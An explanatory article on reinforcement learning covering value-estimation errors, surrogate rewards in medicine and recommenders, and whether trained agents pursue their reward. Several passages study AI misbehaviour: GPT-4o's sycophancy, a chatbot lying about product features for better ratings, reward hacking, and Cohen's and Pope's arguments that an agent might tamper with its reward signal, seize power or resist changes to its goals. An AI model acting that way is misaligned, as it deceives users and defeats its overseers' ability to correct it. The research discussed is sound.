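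| Method | Training data | Average squared TD error | Q error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces TD error directly | The policy's own behaviour | 0.96 | 3% |
| Reduces TD error directly | Very noisy behaviour | 0.09 | 50% |
| Holds the target fixed | Very noisy behaviour | 144 | 25% |

With noisy data, the first method's TD error was 1,600 times lower than the second's, but its Q error was twice as high. A designer therefore can't choose between critics trained by different methods by comparing their TD errors. TD error is more useful for comparing networks trained the same way, because a lower TD error went with a lower Q error when the data came from the policy itself.

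### What happens over thousands of steps?

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these errors build up over long tasks. Its simplest environment is a combination lock, a row of 256 to 4,096 states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the first state. The agent loses 1 point at every step until it reaches the end.

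They compared ordinary DQN with a version that bootstraps only every 64 steps. Its target is

rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₜ₊₆₃ + max Q(sₜ₊₆₄,a′)

with no discounting. Information from the end of the longest lock must pass through about 4,096 one-step targets but only 64 of the longer ones. If each target added an error of 0.01, the total at the start would be about 41 in the first case and 0.64 in the second.

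Such errors matter because the two actions' correct values are close together. In the first state of the longest lock, both actions are worth around −4,100, and the right one is better by only 1 because a mistake there wastes a single step. Accumulated errors of 41 could easily reverse that order unless they were almost the same for both actions.

One-step DQN's performance fell faster than the 64-step version's as the lock got longer. The two had similar TD errors, but one-step DQN's Q errors were much larger and grew with distance from the end. Larger networks, smaller learning rates and slower updates of the target network helped little or not at all. The data covered every state and action evenly, so gaps in the data can't explain the result.

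Park and colleagues then used four simulated robot tasks. In one, an arm rearranges eight cubes. In two others, it solves versions of the puzzle Lights Out, where pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid walks through a giant maze. The agents learned offline, from recordings alone. The largest datasets had a billion steps, about a thousand times more than usual.

None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or a smaller puzzle, so the data collection was probably not at fault. Networks with 591 million weights and training five times as long helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem.

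Errors in Q can't account for all of this. One of the four methods only imitates the recorded actions and learns no Q at all, and it failed too. Park and colleagues suggest a second difficulty, that the policy must learn which small movement now serves a goal thousands of steps away. Two of their results help to separate the causes:

- Longer targets alone, with the same networks, improved results substantially on many tasks, which points to errors in Q.
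- Splitting the policy in two, with one part proposing a nearby subgoal and the other moving towards it, improved results on a different set of tasks, including the cubes.

Only their own method, SHARSA, which shortens both horizons, made real progress on all four tasks. It still didn't master them all.

### Bounds instead of longer targets

Longer targets have a drawback with recorded data. A 64-step target is calculated as if the agent will repeat the next 63 recorded actions. If one of them was a blunder, it lowers the target for the first action, even if that action was good.

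Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, use long recordings in a way that avoids this. Acting as well as possible from now on can't be worse, on average, than repeating the recorded actions for a while and acting as well as possible after that. A recording therefore gives a lower bound on the value of its first action. Their method, LQL, keeps the ordinary one-step loss and adds a penalty when an estimate breaks such a bound:

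penalty = max(0, recorded rewards + γⁿ × later estimate − current estimate)²

In the corridor, suppose the network correctly estimates 10 for collecting at C but only 2 for walking at A. A recording of the walk from A to C gives a lower bound of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 for the estimate at A. The penalty is (8.1 − 2)², or about 37, and reducing it raises that estimate directly, even if the estimate at B is still wrong. A recording with a blunder would give a bound that the estimate already satisfies, so the penalty would be zero.

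A second penalty lowers estimates. Suppose the best action at A has an estimate of 8.1, and the estimate at C has risen to 20. Walking from A to C would then be worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, which is more than the 8.1 estimated for the best action. The penalty lowers the estimate at C until the value of walking there matches 8.1.

Abraham and colleagues tested LQL on five tasks in the giant humanoid maze, where an attempt can last 4,000 steps and the agent gets no credit until it reaches the goal. Unlike Park's agents, theirs could also practise after learning from the recordings.

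| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| One-step targets | 0% |
| 4-step targets | 38.4% |
| 64-step targets | 6.1% |
| LQL with 64-step recordings | 75.7% |

The 64-step targets worked well on the combination lock but poorly in the maze, probably because of the data. The maze recordings came from a humanoid wandering about, so the recorded actions were often poor ones for the goal in question. LQL's success rate ranged from 31% to 99% across the five tasks.

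No reward in the maze is above zero, so no true value can be either. With one-step targets, the average estimate rose above zero in 14 of 15 runs, and in some runs it passed 900. With LQL, it stayed within the possible range.

LQL has a weakness when outcomes involve chance, because its bounds hold only on average but the program checks them against single recordings. Suppose an action earns 10 points or nothing with equal probability, so it is worth 5. Recordings that earn 10 trigger the lower-bound penalty, which pulls the estimate up, but recordings that earn nothing trigger no penalty. If this penalty and the ordinary loss have equal weight, the estimate settles at about 6.7 without discounting. Abraham and colleagues prove that such false penalties stay below a fixed limit however long the recordings are. When they added random noise to the robots' actions, LQL did at least as well as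 one-step learning at every noise level. This suggests that LQL tolerates moderate noise in movement, but the test didn't cover tasks where rare chance events decide the outcome.

### How a policy finds the critic's mistakes

Overestimation also affects methods that train a separate policy network. The actor is trained to raise the critic's score, so it moves towards actions that the critic overrates, as in the earlier example of the motor setting. Even a critic that is accurate for nearly all actions can therefore mislead the actor.

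In one of their set-ups, Abraham and colleagues limited this search to sixteen actions proposed by a network that imitates the recordings. The agent takes the one with the highest Q. If all sixteen were equally good and the errors were like those in the first example, Q would still overestimate the chosen action by about 1.77 points. An actor that follows the critic's gradient can search a whole range of actions, including some that appear in no recording.

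An agent that learns only from recorded data can't try an overrated action and discover that it yields little reward, so designers often make its Q estimates pessimistic. The best-known technique, clipped double Q-learning, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target. Nagarajan and colleagues say that two actor-critic methods, TD3 and soft actor-critic, popularized it.

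In the example with ten equal actions, suppose the first critic picks the action and the second has independent errors. The table shows the average value that enters the target when the true value is 0.

| Value used in the target | Average |
|---|---|
| First critic's estimate | 1.54 |
| Second critic's estimate | 0 |
| Lower of the two | −0.05 |

Taking the lower of the critics' estimates turns a large upward bias into a small downward one. A slight underestimate is usually safer, because maximizing Q does not push the policy toward underrated actions. However, the agent may never try a good action for which the critics give different estimates.

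Taking the lower of the critics' estimates fails when the critics share a mistake, and Singha's method of trusting the reward less where networks disagree has the same weakness. Raising the number of critics from two to ten made almost no difference in Park and colleagues' long robot tasks. Abraham and colleagues used the lower estimate for one group of tasks and the average for another, so no single amount of pessimism seems right for every task.

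Designers can also restrict the policy instead of the critic. One of the methods that Park and colleagues tested, SAC+BC, trains the actor to maximise

Q(s, actor's action) − α × (distance from the recorded action)²

A large α keeps the actor to actions the critic has data on, but it also keeps the actor close to the recorded behaviour even where that behaviour was poor.

### Learning without a critic

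A program can avoid all these biases by using only observed returns from the current policy, as GRPO does for language models. But these returns are noisy, because the return after an action also reflects everything that happened later.

Suppose an agent's task takes hundreds of steps and ends in success or failure. One opening move gives it a 51% chance of success and another gives it 50%. The agent would need to try each move about 20,000 times before the expected difference in results was twice its standard error. A critic that estimated both probabilities correctly could rank the moves immediately. But if the critic's estimates were 49% for the first move and 50% for the second, it would rank the worse move higher, and further attempts would help only if they corrected the critic.

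| Learning signal | Source of bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| One-step target | The critic's estimate of the next state | Low |
| n-step target | The critic's estimate n steps later, plus poor recorded actions if the data are old | Medium |
| Full return from the current policy | None | High |

Larger batches reduce the noise but not the critic's errors, which is why they favoured GRPO in the comparison by Wei and colleagues. Longer tasks make the choice harder because they worsen both problems. More events follow an early action, so its contribution to the reward is harder to isolate, and a critic's errors can pass through more targets.

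### Missing the reward or earning the wrong one

When an agent behaves badly, its designer needs to know whether it is failing to get reward or is being rewarded for the wrong behavior. The designer can often find out by running the agent and adding up the rewards it receives.

The humanoid trained with one-step targets had a sound reward but an inaccurate learned Q. Its estimates were far above zero, although it never reached the goal. In CoastRunners, the boat that circled the lagoon outscored human players by 20%. A perfect critic would have predicted that high score correctly, but the boat still would not have finished the race.

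If the predicted and measured returns are both low, the critic may be accurate, and the agent may not have found a better policy. In that case, more exploration might help more than a better critic.

The two faults need different remedies. More data, longer targets and pessimistic critics can help an agent that fails to maximize its reward, but they may do harm if the reward itself is flawed. A more accurate Q can then lead the agent to a policy that earns more reward but that the designer likes less. In the earlier example of four policies, correcting a critic that underrated D would have moved the agent from the best policy to D, the worst.

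## What happens when the outcomes that matter arrive after the reward?

An agent can earn the highest reward and still disappoint its designer if the results that matter come too late for the reward to include them. A hospital wants its patients to be alive in three months, a video service wants to keep its subscribers, and someone who asks a chatbot for advice wants the advice to turn out well. Training can't wait that long after every action, and often nobody measures the late result. Designers therefore reward something they can measure early, which statisticians call a surrogate outcome. Medical researchers use a surrogate outcome when they judge a heart drug by its effect on blood pressure rather than on heart attacks.

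### When can an early measurement replace a late one?

In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the standard condition for using a surrogate in place of a late outcome. Once we know a patient's surrogate outcome, knowing which treatment the patient received must not help us predict the late outcome any better. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) sets out causal assumptions that together ensure that this condition holds. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the surrogate. No unmeasured factor may influence both the surrogate and the late outcome, or both the treatment and the late outcome. Random assignment of the treatment rules out the second kind of factor.

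Suppose a video service tests a new ranking of its videos, and users watch 5 more minutes a day. In the past, each extra minute has led to 0.2 more visits in the following month, so the service expects 1 more visit per user. But the new ranking gets those minutes by promoting clickbait, which makes users trust the service less and costs 3 visits. The full effect is

(5 × 0.2) − 3 = −2 visits

The surrogate captures only the part in brackets. A more precise estimate of the 0.2 wouldn't help, because the loss also affects the outcome through a path that doesn't involve minutes watched. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes such paths as common in practice and notes that nobody can check for them directly in data that lack the late outcome.

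A hidden difference between users can reverse the result even without a second path. Suppose another change adds 6 minutes of viewing for half of the users and removes 2 minutes for the rest. The first half watch out of boredom, and extra minutes don't bring them back more often. For the others, each extra minute adds half a visit. Average viewing rises by 2 minutes, and an extra minute adds 0.25 visits on average, so the service expects a gain of 0.5 visits per user. But the first half visit as often as before and the others visit once less, so visits fall by an average of 0.5 per user.

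Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) warns that this can occur even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated.

Learned value functions depend on a similar condition, the Markov property described earlier. If the service's description of a user leaves out trust, V will miss the damage from clickbait just as the surrogate did.

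One remedy is to combine many early measurements into a single prediction of the late outcome, called a surrogate index. Using more measurements makes it more plausible that they capture every way an action affects that outcome. But *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) points out that the method also assumes the measurements predict the outcome equally well in the old data and in the new experiment. For example, a service that has never shown clickbait has no data on what time spent on clickbait leads to.

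### Clinical scores or survival in sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), adjusting the doses as the patient's condition changes. Researchers have trained agents on hospital records to recommend these doses.

Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, rewarded an agent for improvements in a patient's organ failure score and in lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. They added 15 points at the end if the patient survived and subtracted 15 if not. The clinical measurements give the agent feedback within hours on whether a dose seems to be helping. But fluids, for instance, can raise a patient's blood pressure soon after a dose and later collect in the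 lungs, which can also affect survival.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used only survival as the reward when training the "AI Clinician", giving it 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise. This reward is much closer to what doctors want, but it gives the agent a single number for a series of decisions. In a separate set of records, deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses the agent would have recommended.

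That result is weaker than it looks. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses sepsis to show how such comparisons can mislead. Doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, who are also the most likely to die. Even a policy that never recommended any drug would appear to do well, because the patients whose treatment matched it would mostly be healthier to begin with.

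Stricter methods count only the patient histories that are consistent with the new policy, but there may be very few. If doctors agree with the policy half the time, and each patient needs 15 decisions, about one history in 33,000 matches it at every decision. Rewarding survival avoids the gap between clinical scores and survival, but researchers still can't show from old records alone that the new policy would save more patients.

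### Clicks, watch time and retention

Online services can run the experiments that sepsis researchers lack, by giving a random group of users a changed version and comparing them with everyone else. But most of these tests last only a few weeks. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities discussed how well short tests predict long-run effects. They collected several cases in which the effect changed sign:

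| Change | Early effect | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Higher than in the comparison group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from its ranking | Impressions rose by about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos lower | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Higher than in the comparison group after three months |

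An agent that received watch time as its reward after three weeks would have learned to undo YouTube's change.

Most participants thought that such reversals were rare, and that published examples exaggerate how common they are because a reversal makes a better story. They named some exceptions, including changes to content quality and games that take so much money from players that they leave. The best evidence for their view is *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which compared predictions from the first 14 days of 200 Netflix tests with the effects measured over 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, and no prediction would have led Netflix to launch a change that proved significantly harmful.

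This test was fairly easy to pass because most of the changes had no detectable effect at 63 days, and the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average they were supposed to predict. The predictions also missed 35% of the changes that the longer measurement would have approved. Netflix's researchers think this is acceptable because shorter experiments leave room for more of them, and running 53% more would make up for the missed improvements. A designer who worries about a rare but serious harm can't make up for missing it by running more experiments.

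Retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, is also only a surrogate if the aim is to benefit them, because people can return to a service every day and wish they didn't.

### A podcast recommender with a 60-day reward

Spotify has put a longer-term reward into practice. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe how its earlier system recommended the podcast that a user was most likely to try. The new one estimates a Q-value for each podcast the user hasn't heard before:

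Q = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected number of later days with a listen)

The count of later days covers about two months, with no discounting. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of trying a celebrity interview and, after trying it, would return on 2 later days. The user has only a 10% chance of trying a history series, but would then return on 9. The interview scores 0.2 × (1 + 2) = 0.6 and the series scores 0.1 × (1 + 9) = 1, so the new system recommends the series.

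Maystre and colleagues tested this on the app's home screen in twelve countries or regions. They showed each user one recommendation and tracked the results for 60 days. Among users for whom the choice of method made a difference, the new system increased the minutes spent listening to the recommended show by 81% and the number of days with listening by 32%. Fewer people tried the recommended show, so anyone judging the systems by first listens would have rejected the better one.

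These figures cover only the recommended show, and users may have spent less time on other shows. A larger experiment also found improvements across the whole app, and Spotify now uses the method in several places. Neither measure shows whether listeners were glad they spent the extra time.

The method works partly because it predicts so little. Maystre and colleagues compare learning how one recommendation changes a user's total listening over two months to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifelong health. They instead assume that a recommendation matters in the long run only through the user's listening to that show, and that it makes no difference how the user discovered it. In illustrative experiments, assumptions of this kind cut the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000. The Q-values would be wrong if these assumptions failed, for example if users who follow a recommendation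 lose interest sooner than those who search for a show.

The system also has to observe listeners for 60 days before it can learn how often they return, so it can't yet learn this for a podcast released last week. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that predicts the 60-day result from listening so far and revises the prediction as new data arrive. The method also tracks how uncertain each prediction is, so the recommender keeps trying a show whose first listeners may have been untypical. Spotify also uses this method.

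### Checking surrogates against past experiments

A company that has run some long experiments can use them to check which early measurement would have led to the best decisions. Netflix compared a new decision metric with its old one in this way on 123 past tests, and then adopted the new one. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes the method. The company doesn't have to prove that the surrogate covers every path by which a change affects the long-term outcome, because the late results already include the effects of any paths it misses.

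But the check applies only to changes like those in the past. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where users who are active on day 7 also tend to be active on day 60. If a team then notifies everyone every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise without the habit that used to lead to activity on day 60. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because training searches for whatever raises the early number, including methods that no team had tried when the company did the check.

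Old experiments can also suggest a link between clicks and retention that doesn't exist. Suppose a company runs a hundred tests of changes that do nothing. In some of them, the test group will by chance get more of the enthusiastic users, who both click more and stay longer. Across the tests, clicks and retention will then rise and fall together, even though none of the changes affected either. One solution is to split each test's users at random into two halves, and compare the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on retention in the other. Because the halves contain different users, chance differences in one are unrelated to those in the other, while any real effect should appear in both.

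Long trials also have limits. Companies usually stop tests early when the results are very good or very bad, so the trials that run long are unrepresentative. The product may also change during the trial. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change to a service keeps affecting users after any early measurement, which violates the condition that the change affects later outcomes only through what was measured. They still conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few can reveal a bad surrogate.

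### Immediate approval of a chatbot's answers

People usually rate a chatbot's answer before they have acted on it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,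 OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The trial used the same kind of evidence as the new reward, so it was unlikely to expose the reward's flaw. A larger trial of the same kind would only have measured users' immediate approval more precisely. However, OpenAI's explanation is tentative, because the update combined several changes and the company said only that each may have played a part.

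### Feedback after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a way to collect feedback that reflects later outcomes without waiting for them. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer choosing between three products. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which products meet it. In ordinary RLHF, the customer rates the conversation when it ends. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the customer makes a decision, a second model simulates the result, and then the customer gives feedback.

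Under RLHF, the chatbot can raise its rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution. Under RLHS, the same lie doesn't raise its rating, because the simulated result depends on the television's real features.

The researchers scored each customer's outcome as −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest scored 1. In simulation, customers averaged −0.71 with a small model trained by PPO on immediate feedback and +0.18 with one trained on hindsight feedback. The hindsight average was still +0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated the results, though less accurately.

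Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways:

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot, because the difference appeared only after people knew what they had bought.

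A larger language model, rather than people, played the customer, simulated the results and gave the ratings used for training. The purchases were also imaginary, and a customer could learn at once whether the television was suitable. Advice about a career or a marriage has no table of correct features from which to simulate the result. If the simulator consistently left out some outcome, such as a product breaking down, the chatbot could learn to recommend unreliable products because those recommendations would still get good ratings in hindsight.

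The paper also proves that feedback approaches the ideal as the simulation gets longer. Simulating N steps ahead changes the comparison between two answers by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (range of possible rewards) / (1 − γ)

compared with simulating for ever. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, this limit is 9 with no steps ahead, about 1.1 with 20 and about 0.05 with 50. But the limit shrinks only because discounting gives later results less weight. If the designer cares just as much about a harm that appears at step 200, the theorem gives no reason to stop at 50.

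In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term good. Their example is someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest is losing interest. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but repeating it over weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, an effect that rating each answer separately would not reveal.

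They suggest three kinds of training signal, ordered from least to most effort. The first scores each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user to tolerate uncertainty. This is another surrogate, and researchers would have to check it against later outcomes. The second is a model that predicts the outcome from an unfinished conversation, which amounts to a learned V. The third is to follow up with users who agree to it and compare whole conversations by their outcomes.

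Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups would be noisy and raise privacy concerns, but reply that companies already train on engagement, which shapes users' lives without anyone checking how. This is a good argument for measuring later outcomes, but whether a chatbot trained on those measurements would improve people's lives remains to be tested.

### When the system changes the person who judges it

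So far, the late judgement has been the standard, and the difficulty has been getting it in time. This assumes that the system hasn't changed what the person wants in the meantime. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when a system can change what people want.

In one of their examples, an AI chooses whether to show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. The table compares three rounds of conspiracy theories with doing nothing, which counts as 0.

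| Whose judgement supplies r | Total for three rounds | What the AI learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show conspiracy theories |
| Bob's before the change | −300 | Do nothing |
| Bob's after the change | +300 | Show conspiracy theories |

Recommender systems that add up clicks are closest to the first row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the last row, since annotators judge an answer after it may have persuaded them. Hindsight feedback also comes after any persuasion, so although a disappointed customer can still report that the television lacks 8K resolution, the converted Bob will sincerely say he is grateful.

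Having r always represent the earlier judgement would be a mistake. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when training began, the AI would keep showing him conspiracy theories even after he had changed his mind. It would also prevent good changes. For example, a therapy chatbot that served only its client's initial preferences might reinforce habits of thought that the client would later want to give up.

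A system that serves a person's earlier preferences may still change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that maximised his original preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Adding Bob's state of mind to the state repaired many of the rewards discussed earlier. Here it would let the designer distinguish the earlier Bob's ratings from the later Bob's, but the designer would still have to decide which ratings count. The numbers in the table aren't enough to decide this. They could stay the same if we replaced the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child dislikes at first and later loves, and many people would then side with the child's later judgement.

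Changing the horizon helps with some kinds of influence and makes others worse. An AI that looked only one or two rounds ahead would gain nothing by converting Bob, because the later ratings wouldn't outweigh the first. But the same short horizon would encourage clickbait, because the resulting loss of trust appears only later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or makes the system extremely cautious. One of their own proposals allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. The AI could then give help that both versions of Bob welcome, such as fixing his internet connection. Where their preferences conflict, as they do over conspiracy theories, the AI may have to do nothing.

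Anderson and colleagues would let users choose a mode in advance, see why the chatbot disagrees with them, and overrule it at any time. This makes the choice more open, but the right to overrule still favours the later judgement. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, but later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. If the assistant obeys, it breaks the promise she asked for, and if it refuses, it denies her the right to change her mind.

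## Does a trained system pursue the reward it was trained on?

Even if a designer has decided whose judgement should count, and the reward matches that judgement correctly, the trained system may still do something else. Here, a system "pursues" an outcome if its actions keep bringing that outcome about when circumstances change, whether or not it has anything like a wish. Pursuing any of several outcomes can earn the same reward in training, in which case only a change of circumstances shows which one the system has learned to pursue.

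A trained system would pursue the reward it was trained on if its Q were correct in every situation and it always took the action with the highest Q. But a network learns Q only from the situations that occur in training, and many systems choose actions with a separate policy network that doesn't use Q after training.

### When the coin moves

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on it with PPO. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, so the reward matched the intended goal. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

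This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to the new situation but its goal does not. Unlike in reward hacking, the reward is sound and the agent scores badly on it.

The reward couldn't prevent this, because going right and going to the coin earned the same amount in every training level. The network could learn whichever was easier. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

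An agent that ignores coins will still run into some, so counting the coins it gets can hide the fact that it isn't pursuing them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent needs a key to open each chest, and it is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key let the agent earn more reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The designers had not rewarded the intermediate step of collecting keys, but the agent treated it as a goal.

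The critic in CoinRun learned its own mistaken goal. It gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there, and the highest just before the final wall. When Langosco and colleagues made this wall passable, the agent ran straight through all 114 times. If the policy had followed the critic, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. A policy can therefore depart from its critic, and the researchers note that this could happen even if the critic had learned the true values.

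These were small networks playing simple games, so the experiments establish that the problem exists, not how common it is in current systems.

### Why reward might not become the goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that a trained agent does not, in general, pursue reward. In policy-gradient training, the reward helps set the size and direction of each change to the weights. The network does not have to receive the reward as an input or represent it in any way.

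A trainer might press a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a bin. The update strengthens whatever computation led to that action. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* quotes Turner's example of such a computation, a rule to grab anything that looks like trash near the centre of view. The rule doesn't refer to the button. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, it has no habit of trying to get the button pressed. A robot that pursues tidiness would have a reason not to press the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

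Turner argues that training an agent by selecting for high reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as trash ending up in the bin. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people try to have as many as possible.

The argument relies on some assumptions of its own:

- Early in training, the agent doesn't already choose actions because they will bring reward. Otherwise, the updates would strengthen that way of choosing.
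- The agent doesn't try tampering with its reward while it is still learning.
- The habits that training builds remain directed at things like trash and bins as the agent becomes more capable.

Exploration matters because pressing the button once may change what a Q-learning agent does. Suppose tidying earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.9, so tidying forever is worth 10. If the robot itself happens to press the button and receives 10 points, the bootstrapped target for pressing is 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19. Once its estimate approaches that target, the robot will prefer the button. The theorems that guarantee Q-learning will find the best policy assume that the agent tries every action repeatedly. Turner points out that a real-world agent that tried everything even once would soon destroy itself, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

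Even if Turner is right, the agent may not be safe. Turner's colleague Quintin Pope remarks that the agent might seek control of the button to stop anyone from changing its goals.

### Why a capable agent might seize the reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue for the opposite conclusion. They consider an idealised agent that must infer its goal from its observations. The reward is meant to signal that something in the world is satisfactory, but no observation can rule out the possibility that the goal is the reward signal itself.

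In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates this with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and a program passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its rewards in two ways. Either they depend on the number on the box, or they depend on the number that the camera sees. In ordinary experience the two numbers are the same. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations change only if they predict the observations with different probabilities:

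new odds = old odds × (probability under the camera explanation / probability under the box explanation)

Here the fraction is always 1, so if the agent starts by giving the camera explanation a 1% chance, that chance is still 1% after a million steps.

The agent could find out by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. Suppose this costs 10 points of reward in lost time, and that controlling the camera would bring an extra 0.2 points per step. The test is worth its cost if

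1% × 0.2 × (steps remaining) > 10

which means more than 5,000 steps. With only 100 steps left, the expected gain is 0.2 points, and the agent does better to carry on with its work. An agent with a longer horizon runs the test and finds that the camera explanation is right, because the program does in fact reward whatever the camera reads.

From then on, its best plan is to keep the card in place, so a sufficiently capable agent might try to gain power over anyone who could remove it. The box's output matched the designer's aim perfectly, so a better reward would not have helped.

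In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen discusses how each of the six assumptions behind this conclusion might fail. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe above 35%, assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2070.

| What the argument assumes | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person | Agents that can succeed without asking where reward comes from, such as a chess program |
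| It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly | Agents that expect the worst from unfamiliar actions, or stay close to imitating people |
| It has no strong initial bias against the camera explanation | Agents that have only ever seen chessboards |
| Testing the two explanations costs little | Agents with short horizons, or agents that have stopped learning |
| An agent with enough possible actions can probably take control, unless theory rules it out | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until the episode ends |
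| A much more capable agent can beat people in a contest that it is possible to win | Only if nobody ever builds agents that capable |

Holding up the card is an example of reward tampering, which is interference with the process that supplies the reward. An agent can tamper with the program that computes the reward or, as with the card, with the information the program receives. One proposed remedy is an agent that judges every plan by its present reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by rewriting the function, because it would judge that plan by the present function too. But Cohen objects that the agent would still have a reason to feed its reward function false observations.

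### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the dispute is about wording. Cohen says that a chess program "believes reward comes from winning at chess", while others would say that it just wants to win at chess, and he accepts that these describe the same behaviour. They disagree in substance about how likely training is to produce an agent so sure of the intended explanation of its reward that it never considers another.

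Cohen's main argument against Turner's side concerns an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to notice what raises the score and then do more of it. Critics replied that people do this by starting with expectations about what counts as success and updating them for each game. Cohen thinks this is the same as deliberately seeking reward. He adds that an agent that found this strategy effective in games would try it elsewhere and find that it worked there too.

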